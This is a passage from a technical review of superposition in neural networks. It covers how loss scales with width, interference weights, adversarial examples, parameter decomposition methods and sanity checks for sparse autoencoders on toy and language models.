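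Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, checked whether models use all these rows by measuring the rows' lengths in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. When a toy network drops a feature, the length of that feature's row falls to about zero. None of the language models they measured had such a row, so they concluded that the models represent every token. But superposition also requires that a decoder can recover each feature, and row length doesn't measure this. The row of a token that rarely occurred in training might also have kept some length from its random starting weights.

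Hidden layers are harder to test because nobody has a list of their features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the evidence for superposition there as only indirect. It consists mainly of the interpretable directions that sparse autoencoders find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, at the same sparsity, sparse autoencoders could describe word embeddings more accurately after the embeddings had passed through a small network with random weights. An untrained network can therefore make data look more like superposition, which is a reason to treat evidence from sparse autoencoders with caution.

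### Polysemantic neurons that form by accident

Superposition was proposed partly to explain polysemantic neurons, which are easy to find in real networks. For example, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to each class in a dataset. For positive and negative film reviews from the IMDB dataset, the two selections overlapped by more than 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for two random selections. The reviews' shared vocabulary could explain part of this overlap.

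*What Causes Polysemanticity?* gives the rival explanation, that random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron even when other neurons are free. A simple calculation, not from that paper, shows how common such accidents could be. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons for 100 features, and each feature starts with its strongest connection to a random neuron. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting on the same neuron, so about five pairs will share a neuron, even though there are ten neurons for every feature.

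In this calculation, a feature shares its neuron with 99/m others on average, where m is the number of neurons, so accidental sharing becomes rarer in wider layers, just as interference does under superposition. Retraining from different starting weights would not clearly distinguish the two explanations either, because both accidental pairs and the overlaps between independent features in superposition would change from run to run.

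### Directions at nearly right angles

The dot product, or overlap, of two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions has an average square of 1/m. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore about 0.016. Liu and colleagues scaled the rows in their language models to length 1, compared every pair, and found that the average squared overlap roughly followed 1/m, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

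The prediction therefore holds approximately, but rows with random weights would also pass this test. Training had a more specific effect in the toy networks, where the overlaps between common features varied less than those between random directions. A negative bias can cancel interference only up to a certain size, so training keeps the overlaps from getting large. Liu and colleagues made this comparison only for the toy networks.

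The prediction about rare features has even less support. In the toy networks, common features had longer rows and were more likely to keep small overlaps. Similarly, in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, a linear decoder could read the most frequent words, while most others needed a nonlinear one. Liu and colleagues measured both token frequencies and overlaps in language models, but did not examine whether rare tokens overlap more. Anyone could test this on open models, but the result would be hard to interpret because rare tokens also receive less training.

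### How loss should depend on width

A language model's loss falls approximately as a power of the model's size. Researchers call this a scaling law. Liu and colleagues propose that superposition causes part of it.

The toy model is the ReLU output model from 2022, with features that can differ in frequency. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and when active it has a value between 0 and 2. In most experiments, pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, so all features are equally common when α = 0, and the tenth feature is a tenth as common as the first when α = 1.

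Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. Strong weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features to almost nothing. Negative weight decay pushed every vector toward length 1, so the model represented nearly all the features.

In the first case, called weak superposition, a network with m dimensions ideally represents the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss comes from the ignored features:

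L ≈ (4/3)(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_n)

The factor 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's value. If α is greater than 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, this sum falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. Doubling the width halves the loss if α = 2 but reduces it by only 13 percent if α = 1.2. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

Under strong superposition, the network represents all the features and the loss comes from interference. If only feature j is active, it adds about Wᵢ·Wⱼ to the reading of feature i, and the square of this averages 1/m. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m for many different frequency distributions. Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions:

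| How feature frequency declines | Measured exponent (prediction: 1) |
|---|---|
| Exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| As a power law with α = 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

The prediction fails when a few features are much more common than the rest. About m²/2 directions can have small, nearly equal overlaps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the remaining, rarer features crowd together and cause most of the loss. The sum of these rarer features' frequencies falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)), which was close to the measured loss when α was large. The argument is heuristic because the researchers could not solve for the best weights.

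### What they measured in language models

Liu and colleagues then evaluated the four model families on four text collections. They assumed that each loss has a part that depends on width and a part that doesn't:

L = C/m^a + constant

The fit used the same C and exponent a for all the models, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constants are needed because some uncertainty about the next word remains however large the model is. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the part of the loss that depends on width.

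They also estimated the exponent for the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained to study scaling. Their loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, and the number of parameters grows as m to the power 2.52, so the loss falls as m to the power −0.88 ± 0.06.

Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. For this α, weak superposition predicts that the loss hardly falls with width (an exponent near 0), while strong superposition predicts an exponent of 1. If tokens are the relevant features, the measurements clearly fit strong superposition better.

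### Other explanations of the same curve

Several older theories lead to the same formula as weak superposition. They assume that networks learn separate skills, starting with the most useful ones, and that the importance of skills follows a power law. If the features that limit a language model are skills with α = 1.9 instead of tokens with α = 1, the formula gives an exponent of 0.9 without any superposition.

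Averaging can also produce an exponent of 1. If many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, the squared error of their average is inversely proportional to the number of parts. Liu and colleagues discuss a theory of this kind, but think it applies to networks with more parameters than the task needs and may be less relevant to language models.

Depth is a more immediate problem, because developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, where m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. In the larger models that Liu and colleagues studied, the number of parameters grows roughly as m³, so depth is about proportional to width. A loss that falls as 1/ℓ would therefore look like one that falls as 1/m. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports a 1/ℓ fall in loss and attributes it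 to similar layers averaging out each other's errors.

Liu and colleagues recognize that part of the loss depends on depth and part on width, and expect the two parts to be similar in size in well-proportioned models. Their fit uses only width, so it cannot separate them. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits both parts to the Pythia models and finds the data consistent with 1/m for width and 1/ℓ for depth. But the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the paper's law about training time.

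When the number of parameters is fixed, a wider model must be shallower, so the effect of width can't be separated from that of depth. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) has this problem in its comparison of 152 shapes of language model at twelve sizes. It also measures a different kind of overlap, based on how the model's outputs respond to changes in its input. A cleaner experiment would vary superposition in language models of the same width and depth.

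Toy models don't always give an exponent of 1 either. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) measured 1.30 ± 0.01 and described this as close to earlier results. If exponents from about 0.9 to 1.3 all count as agreement, a match with the language models is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the last layer but don't show why loss falls throughout the network.

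Testing much wider models could help to distinguish between the explanations. If tokens are the features, the part of the loss that depends on width should disappear once a model has as many dimensions as its vocabulary has tokens. Current models are much narrower than that, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that language may contain more independent features than tokens, in which case the power law would continue past that width.

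### Interference weights

Interference also makes a network's weights harder to understand. Even if researchers knew every feature, many of the calculated connections between them would serve no purpose. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights in their 2025 note.

The 2022 toy model shows how they arise. It multiplies the input by W and then by Wᵀ, so the connection from feature j to output i is the dot product of their directions. For two features in opposite directions, the table of connections WᵀW is

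| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −1 |
| To output 2 | −1 | 1 |

The network only has to copy each feature to its own output, which requires the two 1s. The two −1s are interference weights, which cause errors when both features are active. Olah and colleagues used 100 features and 20 dimensions. Connecting each feature to every output gives 10,000 connections, but only 100 are needed.

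In a copying task, the unwanted connections, or interference weights, are obvious, but most tasks need a more general definition. One option is to compare each connection with what it would be if every feature had its own dimension. Another is to remove the connection and measure the change in loss. Removing a useful connection raises the loss, while removing an interference weight lowers it or leaves it about the same.

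The evidence from real models is that the toy network resembles a one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023. When Olah and colleagues plotted the sizes of the toy network's connections, the plot looked much like the one for the language model's connections from a Hebrew-text feature to the tokens. They also trained a second toy network from different starting weights. The useful connections were large in both toy networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A comparison of two language models had shown a similar pattern.

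This resemblance is weak evidence. The researchers stopped training the toy network early because the two plots matched better at that point. In the toy plot, they identified useful connections by their effect on the loss, but in the language model's plot, they judged them by whether a token fitted their interpretation of the feature. They call the note very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

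In the one-layer model, the useful and apparently useless connections of a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) overlapped in size, so researchers could not remove the interference weights just by ignoring small connections. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model, which had a more complex task and represented 128 features in 16 dimensions.

Measuring how every connection in a large model affects the loss is impractical, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues think it should be possible to test a small sample of them. Such a test would give direct evidence of interference weights in a real model.

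### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly, but a network misclassifies it. The 2022 toy model became more vulnerable to such changes as superposition increased.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks each affect the other, using toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When they increased superposition by making the features sparser, the networks generally became more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They then trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same sparsity, and in one comparison the average interference was about half as large. Keeping sparsity the same matters because changing it also changes the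 inputs used to test the network.

For ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They compared versions trained to withstand attacks of different strengths, and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But robust training may instead make a network ignore many fine patterns in images. Its activations would then be simpler and easier to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

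They also counted how many autoencoder features were active in the last stage of ResNet18. A strong attack that adjusts the image in many steps raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. A single-step attack raised it only to 128, so an attack can leave this count almost unchanged, though single-step attacks also succeed less often.

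Stevinson and colleagues were able to vary superposition directly by narrowing the layer before a classifier's output. They began with toy networks that had to choose the class with the most evidence. If w_s is the direction of the correct class and w_t that of the class the attacker wants, the most efficient attack changes each input in proportion to

v·(w_t − w_s)

where v is the input's own direction. Inputs unrelated to either class are therefore useful to the attacker if their directions overlap with the difference. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this formula, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

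The formula also explains why an attack on one network may work on another. In toy networks, 98 percent of attacks transferred when correlations in the data fixed the arrangement of features, but only 5 percent did when the features were independent and their arrangement varied from run to run.

The researchers then trained vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, on four datasets. When an attack made one of these networks mistake a truck for a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects best when the layer was narrow:

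| Dataset | Correlation, dimensions = 20% of classes | 50% of classes | 100% of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, so a narrow layer was not necessary.

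Part of this correlation follows from how a classifier calculates its scores (this argument is not in the paper). Each score is the dot product of a class's direction with the last hidden layer, so shifting that layer toward "car" also raises the scores of classes whose directions overlap with the shift. In two dimensions, an attack can shift the layer in few other ways. The result therefore explains the pattern of an attack better than why such a small change to the image is enough. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and that it may be a minor cause in some networks.

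### Computation in superposition in language models

No published study appears to have shown directly that a trained language model computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote in June 2026 that the evidence for computation in superposition in language models was still only theoretical, and they tested one consequence of such computation.

According to Hänni and colleagues' theory, a network that computes in superposition over many layers must keep removing interference, or the errors build up. Such a network should therefore react more to a change along a feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of directions, because the mixture is more likely to be interference.

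The researchers changed the activations in an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the network. Small changes had little effect, and larger ones had much more. For each direction, they found how large a change had to be to reach a set level of effect. They then tried mixtures of two directions and fitted the results to

(a/A)^p + (b/B)^p = 1

Here A and B are the changes needed along each direction alone, and a and b are the amounts of each in a mixture with the same effect. If the network is equally sensitive to both directions and p = 2, the mixture has to be as large as a change along one direction. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger, which suggests that the network treats the original directions as special. If p were 2 throughout, a network could single out at most as many directions as it has dimensions, which is too few for superposition.

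Most of the candidate features came from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For these directions, p was about 2.3 across six language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. It was lower, but still above 2, for directions from sparse autoencoders and directions chosen for their large effect on later layers, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. In a toy model of error correction, p was above 2 for the true features and fell toward 2 as the directions were rotated away from them.

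The controls make the result credible, but the effect is small. A change split equally between two equally sensitive directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one of them to have the same impact. For p = 2.3, that is only about 5 percent larger.

The result also has other possible explanations, since a model that only stored features in superposition could benefit from removing interference too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore have evidence for something that computation in superposition requires, but not for the computation itself. A direct test would have to identify the functions a layer computes, then check whether later layers use them and whether they outnumber the layer's neurons.

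## What does success on a toy model say about an interpretability method?

Researchers also use toy models to test interpretability methods. They run a method on a small network whose mechanism they think they know, and compare the result with the answer they expected. If the expected answer is wrong, a method can pass by making the same mistake or fail by describing the network correctly.

Braun and colleagues built the compressed computation model for a test of this kind. They expected a good method to find 100 mechanisms, one for each function. But the network's advantage came from the mixing in its targets, so it is unclear what the methods that passed the test had found.

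### Splitting weights into parts

These methods are forms of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that matter on different inputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

The network that stored two features in one dimension is a simple example. Its weights, W = [1, −1], are the sum of [1, 0] and [0, −1]. When only the first feature is active, removing [0, −1] leaves both outputs unchanged. When only the second is active, removing [1, 0] leaves them unchanged. Each part therefore matters for only one feature.

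Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains a set of components, each as large as the whole network. The components have to add up to the original weights, and on any input, a few of them have to reproduce the network's output. Each component should also be simple, meaning that its matrices should have low rank. To pick the few components, the method uses gradients to estimate how strongly each one affects the output, then keeps a fixed number of the strongest in each batch of inputs.

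This takes a lot of memory and works only if the researcher guesses roughly how many components to keep. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) proposed a version that uses fewer computing resources in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads its input along one direction and writes the result along another.

A small trained function predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, as a number between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so the subcomponent stays whole when g is 1 and can lose any amount when g is 0. Training penalizes any change this causes in the network's output. A further penalty pushes g toward 0, so g should stay high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

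Removing the unimportant parts by random amounts is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If two parts cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. The stochastic method should therefore count both as important.

### What counts as recovering a mechanism

Both methods were first tried on the 2022 superposition model, where the expected result was one component per feature, containing the column of the weight matrix W for that feature. Braun and colleagues call these columns the ground truth, but argue only that they are reasonable candidates, because when a single feature is active, its column alone gives almost the same output as the whole matrix.

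Two numbers measure success. The first is the cosine similarity between each column and the best-matching component, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The second is the ratio of their lengths, which should also be 1.

| Network | Method | Similarity of direction | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 |
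| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The older method found the right directions but made the components about 10 percent too short in the smaller network, where it was also very sensitive to its settings.

Bushnaq and colleagues then made the test harder by inserting a matrix that leaves the hidden layer unchanged. In the small network, the correct decomposition has five parts for W and two for the inserted matrix, which has rank two and so needs two rank-one parts. The stochastic method found these seven parts, and the attribution-based method failed.

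### The result on the compressed computation model

The attribution-based method found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that function. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at a time, the output hardly changed if they kept the components for the active features, but the error rose sharply if they did not. Some components also did part of the computation for a second feature.

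The stochastic method split the input weights, W_in, into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, which matched the older method's result. The older method had also split the output weights, W_out, into about 100 parts, but the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were active together and so formed a single component of rank 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure which answer was right for the output weights. The earlier paper had counted a split into 100 output parts as a success, but they now consider that split a mistake caused by a poor choice of how many components to keep, and they count a single part as a success instead. Their evidence is that the new decomposition matches the network's weights more closely and does not mix in secondary features. The argument is reasonable, but it means there was no known answer for half of the weights.

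The result also depended on how heavily the method penalized importance. With an excessive penalty, it too split W_out into about 100 parts. The importance values then fell far below 1 and the reconstruction worsened, so a researcher could reject this split without knowing the right answer.

### Do the components describe the computation?

One critic of the stochastic method objected that it had explained only the easy half of the network. The input weights read 100 features from a stream with 1,000 dimensions, which is more than enough to tell the features apart. The output weights turn the activity of just 50 neurons into 100 outputs, and for these the method returned the whole matrix.

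A defender replied that this was the correct description. If a network applies one linear map to all its neurons, splitting the map by feature would invent structure. Giving each function its own readout would also add a lot of noise, so we should expect networks that compute in superposition to use a single map. The L⁴ network is consistent with this, since its readout was close to a pseudoinverse of its input weights. But the defender agreed that, under the corrected reading, the compressed computation model was a worse test than the researchers had hoped.

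A geometric argument, which is in neither paper, explains both halves of the result. Suppose each feature has its own part of a matrix, and removing that part must have no effect while the feature is inactive. The part must then output zero for every other feature. This is possible only if the features reach the matrix along linearly independent directions, meaning that no direction is a combination of the others. The 100 directions in the 1,000-dimensional stream are independent, so *any* W_in can be split exactly into 100 such parts. W_out takes its input from 50 neurons, which allow at most 50 independent directions, so it can't be split cleanly into 100 parts.

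By this argument, a network with random, untrained weights should also give 100 input parts and one output component. The naive solution would give only 50 input parts, because it ignores half the features. The test can therefore show that a network reads all 100 features, but it can't distinguish a network that has learned to compute 100 functions from one that has learned nothing. The matrix W of the 2022 model also splits by feature, although that model only stores features.

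The components still closely match the input weights under the corrected reading of the model, because that match never depended on what the network was computing. But the test can't support the further claim that the method had separated 100 computations.

### Results on language models

Before 2026, researchers had applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 and used it to find induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence, in a small transformer trained for that purpose. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of this work had measured whether the decomposition held up when someone deliberately looked for harmful removals.

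Their new version, adversarial parameter decomposition, includes such a search in training. It removes random amounts of the unimportant parts and also looks for the amounts whose removal damages the output most. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to and from the residual stream. The method used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were active at each position in a text.

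There is no answer key for a language model, so the researchers measured how well the parts reproduced its behavior:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

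A model that keeps only the parts labeled important predicts text about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. The deliberate search did more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not robust to a search that long, though they argue that complete robustness would not be desirable either.

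The subcomponents mostly responded to recognizable kinds of text, and the researchers used them to manually change how the model predicts emotions. They also compared their method with transcoders, which approximate a layer with a large set of sparsely active units. Their method had a lower loss for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but this general advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched.

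These results are much better evidence of usefulness than the toy scores, but they don't show whether the parts are the right ones, which the researchers could check in the toy models. On the language model, they could check only whether the parts were sufficient and made sense, and they describe good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. They also note that calling the parts the network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

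### Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data

Because a language model's true features are unknown, researchers also test sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations. They choose random directions as the features, add up a few of them to make each example, and check whether the autoencoder recovers the directions.

How well a method does on a toy model depends heavily on the data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, autoencoders with enough units and a suitable sparsity penalty almost perfectly recovered 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time.

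Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a more crowded space, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them. Unlike the others, it keeps the same number of units active on every example.

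When some features were much rarer than others, as in text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, because the features in their toy data are independent. But their data may be harder than a language model's in one respect, the interference between features. If 20 features with the value 1 are active in 100 dimensions, the interference on any one reading is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45. In the 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B that they also studied, 160 active features would give about 0.26. This comparison is not in the paper, and the true number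 of active features is unknown. So the failure of three designs on the toy data doesn't show that they recover only 7 to 9 percent of a real model's features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. It reproduces several patterns known from language models, including that autoencoders can reconstruct their input well without learning good features. It also revealed a new failure in autoencoders that use matching pursuit, a more elaborate way of choosing active units. These autoencoders improved their reconstruction by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider benchmarks on language models too noisy to tell similar designs apart.

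Reproducing such patterns makes a benchmark more credible, but predicting which design will work best on a language model is a stronger test. TopK has a large lead on synthetic data, but on Gemma, restricted versions of it with partly random weights scored nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the synthetic lead is an artifact of the simple setup, which goes a little too far. They argue elsewhere that the usual scores on language models can't show whether an autoencoder has found the true features. If so, those scores can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

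Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains 35 autoencoders on data with about 16,000 known features. It adds versions with random or shuffled weights and an "oracle" given 4,096 true directions and their exact activations. A benchmark that measures feature recovery should rank the oracle first and the random versions last.

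### Random networks

Another kind of control measures how well a method scores when there is little for it to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

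A language model described each of 100 units per autoencoder, based on the text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words had activated the unit. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

For the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones. Bricken and colleagues (2023) also found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

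A random network can score well because it passes on structure that is already in the text. If the inputs are sums of sparse features, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix R gives RDz, which contains the same sparse features along new directions. So an autoencoder that finds a unit for the word "tasks" in a random network may be describing that network correctly.

The result therefore shows that a high score isn't enough to conclude that a feature was learned in training. It doesn't show that autoencoders invent features or that they find nothing of interest in trained models, and the researchers reject both interpretations.

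A different measure, how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some units responded to many different words with a shared meaning. In random networks, most units continued to respond to one word or a few. The spread is only a rough measure of abstraction, because units that respond to many unrelated words also score highly, as they did in the control with new random vectors.

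### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made the autoencoder partly random instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which units are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction for each unit. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

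The table gives the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best unit identifies a concept, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing units can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering other facts about it.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
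| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version that stayed near its random start also scored 0.88 for the quality of its descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but that comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches on all of them. Across the layers and models tested, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The scores do contain some information about learning, but the differences are much smaller than one would expect if the scores measured the discovery of true features.

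The version with the best results is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so each unit can move a long way toward a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these units have almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, which is correct but doesn't rule out a useful partial match. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of the score doesn't depend on the looser limit.

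The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves. It argues that there would be stronger evidence that a new design learns real features if it clearly beat the partly random versions.

### Which claims can a toy test support?

Success on a toy model can show that a method is able to find a certain kind of structure under certain conditions. The evidence is strongest when researchers fix the answer before running the method, by generating the features or writing the weights by hand. Braun and colleagues included one hand-written network among their tests. When researchers train the network instead, they still know its features, but their account of its mechanism is an interpretation that may later change, as it did for the output weights.

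A toy test can also compare two methods on the same task. On the 2022 model, the stochastic method avoids the older method's shrinkage. This doesn't show that it would also be better on a language model, and TopK's results are a reason not to assume so.

A method's failures on toy models are often more useful than its successes, particularly when its own objective causes them. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) discuss a version of the ping pong design with 64 small circuits in layers of 21 neurons. Groups of eight circuits can be added together into a single rank-one matrix. Because only one circuit is active at a time, the penalty on importance is the same for one merged part as for eight separate ones, so the older objective doesn't favor separating them. The researchers saw signs of the same problem in their language model, where some subcomponents seemed to serve two unrelated computations.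 They added a penalty on parts that are active too often.

To support a claim about computation, a test must also include networks that lack the computation, for comparison. For the compressed computation model, these would include an untrained network and one that only reproduces the mixing. The L⁴ network would be better for the main test, especially the versions with designed codewords, because the researchers chose which neurons each feature uses before any method was run.
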